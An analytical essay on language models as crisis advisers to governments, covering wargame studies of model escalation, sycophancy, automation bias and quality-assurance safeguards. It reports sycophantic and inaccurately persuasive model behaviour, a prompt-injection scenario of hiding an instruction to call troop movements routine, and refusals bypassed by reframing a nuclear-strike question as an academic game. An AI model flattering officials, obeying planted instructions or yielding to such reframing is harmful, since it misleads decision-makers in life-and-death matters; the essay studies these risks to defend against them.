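A few good answers would prove little about a model's reliability, just as four correctly judged missile alarms did not prove that officers would always judge them correctly. A government might need decades to collect a longer record, and models are replaced sooner than that. Hours before the attack on Iran, Trump ordered American agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology within six months. What Maven's users had learned about Claude's mistakes would be of limited help with its replacement.

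Testing a language model on past crises can't fully show how well it would advise in a new one. The model has probably read that the Cuban missile crisis ended without a nuclear war, so good advice about October 1962 may reflect knowledge of the outcome. The same problem affects any model that its makers test on the data they used to build it.

An AI adviser also adapts to the person asking. VRYAN's index would have shown a hawk and a sceptic the same number on any given day, but a language model responds to everything the user has typed, including hints about the preferred answer. Its tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy, called sycophancy, makes it more likely to give that answer. KGB officers in London behaved similarly when they sent Moscow the alarming reports it wanted.

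Agreement from such an adviser is weak evidence. Say that a minister's judgement is right half the time. The adviser agrees in 90 per cent of the cases where the minister is right, but also in 60 per cent of those where the minister is wrong. By Bayes's rule,

P(minister right | adviser agrees) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

P(minister right | adviser disagrees) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2

Agreement raises the minister's chance of being right only from 50 to 60 per cent, but disagreement lowers it to 20 per cent. A leader who is reassured by agreement but dismisses disagreement is therefore giving more weight to the weaker evidence.

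### Planted evidence and shared errors

The neighbour in the border example could fool the ministry's index by sending empty lorries over the bridge, but it would have to know that the ministry was counting them and pay for the fuel. Fooling an AI adviser may be cheaper, because the adviser reads reports and web pages that almost anyone could have written. An adversary can flood the internet with false stories or hide an instruction in a document (a prompt injection), such as one to describe all troop movements as routine. OpenAI says that Astra resists prompt injections significantly better than Sol, but that does not make it immune, and a false news story may contain no instruction to detect.

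Public consultations face a milder version of this problem. Chris Schmitz, a researcher at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Stokel-Walker that AI could quickly undermine them by flooding officials with submissions, and noted that Britain already had an AI tool for objecting to planning applications. A program like Consult could sort such submissions into themes perfectly and still give a false picture of public opinion.

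Offices that use the same model can make the same errors. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, told Congress that Maven gives decision-makers, from front-line operators to the president, a single shared view. This probably prevents many misunderstandings, but a second opinion from another office may repeat the first because both rely on Maven.

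When offices use the same model, their agreement is weak evidence that they are right, just as two warning sensors can agree because they share a faulty computer. The Department of War says that adding Grok to GenAI.mil helps it avoid depending on one supplier. Using models from different suppliers should make identical errors less common, but they will probably still be more common than if the models were independent, because AI companies train their models on much of the same public text.

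Rival states could also use the same model. If each government asked it whether the other's military exercise was cover for an attack, both might get the same false alarm, and each side's precautions would seem to confirm the other's fears. It could also correctly reassure both sides. Both outcomes are conjecture at present.

### What AI advisers do well

One argument for general-purpose AI advisers is that they can read a lot of material quickly. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes a program that read Amharic election results from Ethiopia for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The forecaster estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take a person a week. This could help in the first days of a crisis, when few governments have a week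 for research or enough staff who read a language such as Amharic.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes how its writer asked a FutureSearch program whether the rate of common colds in the United States would halve by 2040. The program read 16 websites within two minutes. After five minutes, it gave a probability of 7 per cent and listed the obstacles, such as the more than 200 viruses that cause colds. Nobody can score the forecast before 2040, but readers can dispute each step of it, which they could not do with VRYAN's monthly number.

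An AI adviser's willingness to state a probability is useful because others can check its forecasts against what happens, and because it becomes harder to present an index of 66 as a "66 per cent chance of attack". Counter-arguments are also easier to get from an AI adviser because, unlike a KGB officer in London or one of McNamara's briefers, it has no career to protect. A minister can ask for the best case against a plan at any hour, and then for a better one, although it is important to ask explicitly because AI advisers can be sycophantic.

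The strongest evidence of AI's forecasting ability comes from tournaments in which people and programs give probabilities for future events. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that models might pass them by mid-2027. Progress was faster than this projection suggests. In July an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems roughly level with superforecasters, the best human forecasters, on its own set of questions. In September an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

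The tournament winners were mostly specialised systems built around language models, with their own research procedures and sometimes their own data, so a president who types a question into a chatbot is not using the system that won. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind these systems. Telling the Future compares the tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests, even though its writer works with one of the competitors.

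Above all, the tournaments test predictions of whether something will happen, but a leader seeking advice needs to know what will happen if the government acts and if it does not. AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tried them about a year before these victories. The systems have probably improved since, but experts at the institute still thought them worse than superforecasters at answering them. The border minister could reasonably give a good deal of weight to an AI forecaster's estimate of the chance of an attack by December, but its estimate of how the neighbour would react to a call-up deserves less.

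### Old faults and new ones

Some weaknesses of AI advisers have no close counterpart in the earlier computer models. Their answers change with the wording and the user, they may follow instructions contained in the evidence they read, and their explanations may not match their calculations. Other weaknesses are older. One faulty language model could mislead several ministries, just as NORAD's test data reached several command posts at once in 1979. Models have also lacked outcomes to learn from since at least RAND's basing study.

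Bad data is an old problem that a better model does not remove. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, an American missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives a toll of 156 civilians, including 120 children, while TRT World's *US confirms use of 'advanced AI tools'* gives 175. The New York Times reported that a preliminary investigation found officers had produced the coordinates from outdated intelligence. The school had been separate from a neighbouring military base since 2016, but military databases still listed the site as a target.

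Some media reports also blamed over-reliance on AI. That is possible, but the Pentagon had not published its findings by late November 2026, and the error in the database would have been dangerous with or without a language model. AI may have left less time to notice the error. Stanley told Congress that AI had cut parts of targeting from days to seconds, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the day of the Minab attack.

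The military has also returned to a measure that misled it in Vietnam. Stanley cited strikes on about 13,000 targets as evidence that AI-enabled warfare works, but that number, like sorties flown or shells fired, measures effort. Iran was still attacking American forces in the region nine months after the war began, and Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". His criticism applies to the people who chose the measure, since by most accounts the software did what they asked.

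Better measures would track what happened after the strikes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found no evidence that early use of AI in American targeting in Somalia had reduced harm to civilians. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever or whatever made the decision.

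## Experiments on AI advice in crises

Researchers cannot observe a head of government following an AI's advice during a war, so they study the models and the people separately. Some put language models in fictional crises and record which actions the models select. Others give people a machine's advice on simpler tasks and record whether they follow it.

### The first simulations

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had a single language model play all eight countries in an invented world. On each of 14 simulated days, every country chose up to three actions from a list ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. No country could win, but the prompts gave the countries conflicting aims and told the model that its actions would have real consequences. Rearming increased a country's military capacity,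 and disarming improved its political stability.

The researchers scored each action by type, giving −2 points for de-escalation, 0 for keeping the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear use. The table shows the results for a neutral scenario, in which no country had attacked another at the start.

| Model | Violent actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
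|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.6% | 0.20% | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 19.1 |

The score can mislead because it is a weighted index, in which many small hostile moves can add up to more than a few severe ones. GPT-3.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-4-Base, even though GPT-4-Base took 17 times as many nuclear actions per simulation. GPT-4 never used violence, but its score was more than twice that of Llama-2-Chat.

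GPT-4-Base was a raw model without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, so its behavior is weak evidence about the products governments buy. Its output justifying one nuclear attack read "We have it! Let's use it." The four models that had the usual training rarely or never used nuclear weapons, but all of them built up their armed forces in every scenario. In some runs of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the escalation score rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in these jumps. They ran only ten simulations per model and scenario, had no human players for comparison, and called the work an illustrative proof of concept.

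*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) made the missing comparison between human experts and language models. In 48 teams, 214 national security experts played a two-move game in which they advised an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same game by writing out a team's discussion and then its choices. The game had no correct answers, but the president gave three priorities, in this order: protect American troops, limit damage to an aircraft carrier's group, and avoid escalation.

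GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. This count weights all actions equally, however, and GPT-3.5 also chose to fire on Chinese vessels more often than the two newer models did. It fired more often when the prompt included the president's priorities. These included an order to avoid escalation, but an order to protect troops ranked above it, which may explain the increase.

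The models also chose more aggressive actions when they wrote a discussion before deciding than when they decided straight away. Their choices did not change significantly when Lamparth and colleagues told them that every player on a team was a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath". An official who asked one of these models to play a hostile cabinet would probably have learned little about that cabinet.

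### Questions with fixed answers

Simulations are slow to repeat, so researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, wrote multiple-choice questions instead. They worked with Scale AI, a company that also markets a chatbot for government use. The tests have no points, opponents or later turns, so they don't reward a model for choosing one answer over another.

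*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 66,473 questions, made by putting different countries into 400 scenarios about escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended less forceful action when advising China and Russia than when advising the United States and Britain.

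The same institute's second benchmark covers nuclear policy. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight newer models each of 9,514 questions five times, with the answer choices in random order. In the escalation questions, a model could recommend no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, or the threat or use of nuclear weapons.

The models recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2 per cent of these answers but nuclear threats much more often. The share recommending either one ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation most often, at 58 per cent, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9 per cent.

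Repeating a question often changed the answer. A model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, ranging from 25 per cent for DeepSeek to 72 per cent for Gemini. For 24 per cent of prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a model recommends a nuclear threat in one run out of five, an official who asks once has a one in five chance of seeing only that recommendation, and otherwise will not see it at all.

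Changing the wording had a smaller effect. The researchers added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible. The share of nuclear options then rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek and by about 4 points for GPT-5.2 and GLM. It did not change significantly for the other five.

Changing the country the models advised had a larger effect. Averaged over all the models, the share was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. This is not necessarily bias, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. But the pattern differs from the 2025 benchmark, where the models were often more forceful for the United States than for China or Russia. Both the questions and the models had changed, so a government should not assume that a known national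 bias will persist in a model's next version.

The fixed answer choices distort some of the results. GLM and Gemini refused to cooperate in about 70 per cent of the arms-control questions. But when Jensen and colleagues reran a small sample with "None of the above" added as an option, the models chose it in 14 of 24 arms-control answers and proposed conditional cooperation all 14 times. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it cannot show whether 8 or 23 per cent is too high.

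### When escalation pays

In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In each turn, each side secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the crises. Neither side ever chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up.

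The rules help to explain this. After each turn, territory shifted towards whichever side had escalated further, in proportion to the gap between their actions, and a large enough lead won the game. The models could see the results of earlier turns, and some scenarios told one side that its opportunity might not come again. A player that made a concession while its opponent kept escalating automatically lost territory, whereas a real leader who escalates may lose allies, money or a capital city. Payne concludes that the taboo on nuclear weapons did not restrain the models. His experiment shows this for a game that rewarded them for breaking it, which is weaker evidence of how they would behave in a crisis where restraint might work.

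Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 per cent. The deadline games also had different stories, so the time limit may not be the only cause. A model's action became all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in GPT-5.2's two cases a random accident built into the game escalated a lesser attack to the maximum.

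GPT-5.2 took part in both the CSIS benchmark and Payne's game, which allows a rough comparison. Part of the difference comes from counting answers in one and whole games in the other. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn, its chance of doing so at least once in 11 turns, the average length of a deadline game, would be

1 − 0.98<sup>11</sup> ≈ 0.20

GPT-5.2 did so in all of its deadline games, so the extra turns explain at most a fifth of that result. The opponent, the deadline and the reward for escalating probably explain much of the rest. A government that tested this model only with single questions would have had little warning of how it played the game.

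*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tested whether models' decisions about a nuclear strike change with the language they reason in. Nine models each made the final decision in a ten-round contest over an invented resource. Only their side had nuclear weapons, and launching them won the game with no possibility of retaliation. Some models recommended a launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the researchers presented it as a move in an academic game. Officials therefore cannot assume that a model that refuses a question will also refuse a reworded version.

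Newer models behave differently from older ones, but there is no clear trend from reckless to safe. GPT-4 was less violent than GPT-3.5 in the 2024 simulations, and GPT-4o behaved less like the human experts than either. Nobody has run the models of 2024 and 2026 through the same crisis, so differences between GPT-4's results in one game and GPT-5.2's in another mostly reflect differences between the games. None of these experiments included GPT-6 Astra.

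### Do people follow the advice?

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how readily people act on bad recommendations in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation from a human or an AI system and could change their answer.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those who knew a little about AI were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on how difficult the task was and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent. A minister who has used a chatbot for speeches and summaries may be in the most vulnerable group, with enough experience to feel comfortable but too little to have seen many failures. Experience protects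 people only if it includes seeing the system fail. The Patriot crew that shot down a British aircraft in 2003, for example, had trained to trust its system.

The participants were members of the public identifying aircraft, a task with a right answer. Business consultants are closer to a leader's staff. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2023) gave tasks to 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. They designed one task, a business case, so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong: the spreadsheet was misleading unless read with the accompanying interviews. Consultants who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to solve the case than those who worked without AI. They were educated professionals with the contrary evidence in front of them, like an analyst with both the lorry count and the report about the beet.

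Expressing doubt in an AI's answers can reduce over-trust. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with it less often and answered more accurately, although some still accepted its wrong answers.

### Flattery and persuasion

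People like sycophantic answers, which makes their reliance on AI harder to correct. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, people who received sycophantic answers about personal disputes became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends than those who received more critical answers. They also rated the answers as better and trusted the model more.

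Border crises differ from quarrels with friends, but sycophancy could easily have a stronger effect in government. A head of government often arrives at a meeting with a view, and subordinates already have reasons to agree with it. If the leader also judges advisers by how helpful they seem, a sycophantic model will compare well with them because it agrees with the leader, whether or not its advice is sound.

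Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026) that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are stronger evidence than a survey because people gave up money as well as expressing an opinion. In an earlier experiment by Hackenburg's group with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), the methods that made language models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A leader therefore cannot treat being convinced by an AI adviser as evidence that it is right.

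### What carries over to a head of government

The instability of the models' answers is the finding most likely to carry over to a real crisis, because it comes from the software and does not depend on who is asking. The rates of escalation carry over least, since they changed so much with the game, the country and the list of options. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) warns military commanders that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from those of their training, and that operators are likely to use a general-purpose assistant for tasks nobody has tested. A real crisis would involve both problems, and a government's version of a model may have its own instructions, documents and tools.

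The results from human participants are harder to transfer to real crises. Most participants in the experiments on reliance and persuasion worked alone with a machine, whereas a head of government has rivals who want to refute a claim and staff who can check it, though staff help only if they look at different evidence. Competing sources should weaken one-sided persuasion in particular, because a foreign minister can rebut the model's argument in the same meeting.

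Time pressure probably makes people check AI advice less carefully, though it could make a leader either more or less reliant on that advice. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research institute, hosted a simulated crisis over Taiwan in which people playing leaders slowed down to examine the reasoning behind AI recommendations. This response is the opposite of automation bias, and may be wise when leaders have days to decide but dangerous when they have minutes. One exercise cannot establish how often leaders would react this way, and the players knew that AI was the subject.

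Experts also dealt with AI in the Taiwan game of Lamparth and colleagues, although the system was a weapon and gave no advice. The researchers told some teams that it was highly accurate and others that it was not, but this made no statistically significant difference to the experts' choices. With only 48 teams, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The result is still troubling, because people who ignore a system's stated accuracy cannot adjust their reliance to it.

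These two exercises come closest to testing AI and officials together, but neither measured whether a language model's advice made decisions better or worse. Jensen and colleagues list this question for future research, along with collecting experts' answers to their nuclear scenarios. A useful experiment would give experienced officials the same crisis with and without an AI adviser, record their first judgement, and plant errors that their staff could find. Because the stakes would still be invented, it could show whether officials catch a bad recommendation in an exercise, but not whether a frightened president would catch one in a real crisis.

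## Safeguards for leaders who use models

Officials can take precautions against bad advice without waiting for better experiments. Governments have used some for years to check ordinary models, and researchers have recently tried others on people working with AI.

### Weighing the harm of being wrong

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, whose 1990 study describes VRYAN's power index, also proposed a better way to write intelligence estimates. On the gravest questions, it wanted analysts to use comparative risk assessment instead of giving single firm conclusions, such as their 1984 denial that Soviet leaders feared an attack. They would describe each major explanation of the evidence in full and give it two weights, one for the probability that it was correct and one for the harm the United States would suffer by wrongly rejecting it.

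The Board gave three possible explanations for Soviet behaviour. Soviet leaders might have been spreading propaganda to slow American rearmament, exaggerating the threat because of a power struggle in the Kremlin, or truly afraid of a first strike. The Board accepted that an analyst in 1984 might reasonably have thought one of the first two was the most likely, but wrongly rejecting the third would have been far more dangerous.

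The best decision can depend on the less likely of two explanations, as an invented calculation shows. Suppose NATO is about to hold a large nuclear exercise, and analysts think there is an 80 per cent chance that the Soviet alarm is propaganda and a 20 per cent chance that it is genuine. They score the harm of each outcome on an arbitrary scale.

| Choice | Loss if propaganda (80%) | Loss if genuine fear (20%) | Expected loss |
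|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the exercise as planned | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| Hold a smaller exercise and announce it | 5 | 10 | 6 |
| Raise nuclear readiness | 10 | 200 | 48 |

The smaller exercise is the best choice, even though the fear that justifies it is probably not real. If p is the probability of genuine fear, a smaller exercise is better than the planned one whenever

5(1 − p) + 10p < 100p

which is true for any p above about 0.053. Analysts who disagreed about whether p was 10 or 40 per cent could therefore still agree on what to do. Raising readiness is the worst choice because it would frighten the Soviet Union further. A fuller table would include the possibility of a real Soviet attack, which might favour higher readiness.

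The method's weak point is its loss figures, because an official can justify almost any precaution by imagining a big enough disaster. Changing the 100 to 10,000, for example, lowers the threshold for p to about 0.05 per cent. The method requires few resources, but the Board argued for it from a single episode and did not test it. The Board also expected no improvement unless policymakers insisted on receiving estimates in this form.

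An AI adviser could quickly list rival explanations and suggest a probability for each, which would make it harder for a leader to settle on a single well-told story. Leaders should judge for themselves how bad each outcome would be, because comparing a weaker military exercise with a risk of war is partly a question of values.

### A railway model and *The AQuA Book*

The British government's rules for checking models came out of a failed competition to run trains between London and Glasgow. In 2012 the Department for Transport worried that a company might win by promising unrealistic payments and then default, so it asked riskier bidders to guarantee a larger loan. According to the National Audit Office's *Lessons from cancelling the InterCity West Coast franchise competition* (2012), the department had no method for calculating the loan when it invited bids and no time to develop one,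 so it reused a model built for internal discussions about protecting train companies from a recession.

Nobody checked the model again for its new purpose. It left out future inflation, so the loan for one bidder, First Group, was set at £252 million instead of about £355 million. The size of the loan also depended heavily on how strongly passenger numbers followed the economy. The department set this factor at 1.4 in the loan calculation but 1.8 elsewhere in the competition. Using 1.8 and correcting for inflation would have raised one bidder's loan by more than 250 per cent.

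Several reviews missed the error. A three-day review in July 2012 gave the project a green rating, which reassured senior managers, but its reviewers had not set out to check the calculations. The error emerged only after a rival bidder, Virgin, went to court and the department hired the accountants PwC to help prepare its defence. The department cancelled the competition that October. By December it had spent an estimated £8.9 million on the competition, the court case and the reviews that followed.

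HM Treasury's *Review of quality assurance of Government analytical models* (2013) recommended appropriate checks for every model on which important decisions depended. These could include an outside audit or a parallel build, in which somebody makes a second version of the model to compare with the first. The first edition of *The AQuA Book* followed in 2015. The current edition, which the Government Analysis Function published in July 2025, defines four roles: a commissioner who asks for the analysis, an analyst who does it, an assurer who checks it and an approver who signs it off.

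The Government Analysis Function asks for more checking when a decision depends heavily on one analysis or when officials reuse old work, as they did with the railway model. Analysts should log each assumption, its likely effect, its reliability and who approved it. They can also set a "sunset date", after which nobody should use the analysis. A sunset date of two weeks might have kept an outdated curve projecting 4,000 deaths a day off British television in October 2020.

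These rules have helped only partly. In a report from the 2021–22 parliamentary session, the National Audit Office found that the quality of checking still varied, that departments often treated uncertainty as a side issue, and that the government relied too much on single best estimates. Thorough checking also takes a lot of work. After consultants made two errors in the cost-benefit analysis of HS2, a high-speed railway, the UK government reported that independent and internal checks of its economic models had taken more than 1,000 days of effort. In a crisis, officials can do little more than say which checks they skipped, so they need to test models beforehand.

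No auditor can check a language model line by line. The Government Analysis Function classes AI as a "black box" and puts more weight on expert review of its output, tests on data its makers did not use, and automatic checks for unexpected behaviour. A ministry could, for example, keep a secret set of questions with known answers and repeat them whenever the supplier changes the model. This test could reveal a sudden drop in accuracy, but a good result would not show that the model could handle a new crisis.

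### Showing how far the answer could move

*Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020), a manifesto by 22 researchers, asks modellers to test their assumptions, avoid needless complexity, be open about the purposes and values behind a model, resist false precision, and admit what they do not know. It recommends a global sensitivity analysis, in which modellers vary all the uncertain inputs at once instead of one at a time. This helps show how much a result depends on guesses, which checking the calculation for errors does not.

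One of their examples was Imperial's projection of 510,000 deaths. Varying only the reproduction number gave 410,000 to 550,000. If the fatality rate also varies, from 0.4 to 1.4 per cent around the central 0.9, the two extremes are

410,000 × (0.4 / 0.9) ≈ 182,000

550,000 × (1.4 / 0.9) ≈ 856,000

Both extremes are unlikely, so a proper analysis would try many combinations and report how often each result occurred. In another example, a model of the safety of buried nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters. But one crucial input, the time water would take to reach the waste, was uncertain by a factor of about a thousand, so the extra detail helped little.

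The Open University of Catalonia, where Saltelli worked, reported some criticism of the manifesto from modellers, though less than Saltelli had expected (UOC, 2020). The manifesto argues from cases and does not show that leaders decide better when they see a wide range of results. A wide range may even help a leader who wants to pick the convenient end of it. It is therefore usually more helpful to publish whether the recommended choice changes across the range. In Report 9, the ranking of policies hardly changed, despite the uncertainty about the number of deaths.

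The equivalent for an AI adviser is to vary the prompt. In the border example, the ministry's staff could write eight versions, including or leaving out each of the three indicators. Running two wordings of each version five times would give them 80 answers, and they could report how many recommended a call-up. They could then repeat the exercise with a sentence saying that the minister favours a call-up. If support rose from 20 to 90 per cent, the minister would know that the advice mostly reflected that stated preference.

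Repeated questioning exposes unstable advice, but a stable answer can still be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes a test of GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and GPT-4.1 and Claude gave their shared wrong answers with high consistency. The sample was small, but the result is a good reason not to treat consistency as proof.

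### Keeping score

A ministry can learn more about an adviser's reliability by logging its forecasts and comparing them with what happens. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)<sup>2</sup>

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose that an AI adviser gives each of five border incidents a 20 per cent chance and one of them happens. Its score is (4 × 0.2<sup>2</sup> + 0.8<sup>2</sup>) / 5 = 0.16. An adviser who had called all five impossible would score 0.20.

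Five forecasts are very little evidence, but a ministry could log hundreds of the AI's forecasts a year on small questions, such as whether a neighbouring country will close a border crossing this week, and compare them with what happened. Saltelli and colleagues credit the success of weather forecasting to testing millions of forecasts against reality, and wartime operations research also depended on comparing advice with results. Officials should also record their own forecasts before seeing the AI's, so that they can tell whether the AI's are better.

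Keeping such a log takes staff time and may embarrass senior people, and the log is still a weak guide to rare crises. When a new model replaces the old one, staff can test it on the more recent logged questions.

### Second opinions that are really separate

Comparing two sources works well only if they make different mistakes, as with the satellites and radars that watched for missiles. Asking several AI models from different developers is easy and cheap, but the models are less independent than they appear. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often chose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any link between them.

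*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured the problem in forecasting. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between their errors is ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by

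(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

For three AI models with ρ at 0.77, the result is 0.85, so the two extra opinions remove only 15 per cent of the variance. For three people with ρ at 0.2, the two extra opinions remove 53 per cent. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from other research and some events surprise everyone. Newer models may also differ from GPT-4o.

Using several models is still worthwhile because differences between their results show officials what to investigate. When the results agree, a separate source of evidence is more valuable than another model. In the border example, three models that use the same lorry count could all be wrong for the same reason, and a guard who opened two lorries could correct the error.

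### Explanations, objections and first judgements

Experiments have often found that people are more likely to accept an AI's bad advice when it explains itself, so asking an AI adviser for its reasons may not protect a leader from its mistakes. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself.

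Explanations can reduce over-reliance on a model if they are easy to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations had this effect only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. A minister's staff can quickly look up a treaty clause that an AI adviser quotes, but checking the adviser's account of a neighbouring state's intentions may take as much work as writing their own.

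Asking people to look for faults in the advice seems more effective. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which people relied less on bad AI suggestions if they had to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. A leader can also ask the AI for the opposing case, but a language model can produce arguments for almost anything, so a persuasive objection is useful mainly for the facts in it that staff can check.

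A model's reaction to an objection is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) describes language models as too confident in their first answers and not confident enough when criticised. In the experiments, a model answered a question and then received advice that supposedly came from another model, sometimes without being able to see its own first answer. Officials could similarly ask for the opposing case in a new conversation, where the model can't see its earlier answer or any hint of what the leader thinks.

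Another method is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. According to *AI Watchdog*, measures of this kind, called cognitive forcing, have reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations have in experiments on single decisions. However, three such measures failed in an experiment where 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, especially among participants who did not much enjoy effortful thinking.

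In a Cabinet meeting, each minister could write down a decision and a probability before anyone opened the AI's assessment. This would take a few minutes and leave a dated record of their first judgements. But ministers who have written down a view may defend it out of pride and ignore good advice, so a government that tried this would also have to check that ministers don't trust the AI too little.

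People also often dislike the measures that help them. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* notes that the measures that reduced over-reliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome, and *Is That Clear?* (2026) reports that people give poor ratings to measures that make them deliberate. Unlike a volunteer in an experiment, a head of government who dislikes such a procedure can abolish it.

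### Someone who answers for the advice

People are more likely to keep following a procedure if they face consequences for skipping it. The railway competition had more than one senior official in charge during its course, and apparently none with clear responsibility from January to March 2012. HM Treasury's review recommended that each model have a single senior owner throughout its life. When ministers receive important advice based on the model, the owner confirms that its users understand its limits and are using its output appropriately. Many organisations consulted for the review also said that analysts must be able to refuse requests for more than a model can support.

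With an AI adviser, the named official could not vouch for the billions of numbers inside the model, but could record which model the staff used, what they asked, how many times they asked and which claims they checked. This would make it harder for a minister to show the Cabinet only the most convenient of five answers. The confusion over the railway competition is good evidence that having no owner does harm, but not proof that appointing one prevents errors. A busy official may sign whatever arrives, or take the blame for a decision that others made.

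Outsiders may not be able to check either. The Government Analysis Function says departments should publish a list of their most important models every year, but may leave some out for national security reasons.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a nuclear launch. Shanahan, a retired American general, calls this an important beginning but notes that it is not binding. In a 2022 UN working paper, the United States, Britain and France promised human control over all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, without mentioning AI. A draft American declaration on military AI contained the same wording, but the published version did not mention nuclear weapons.

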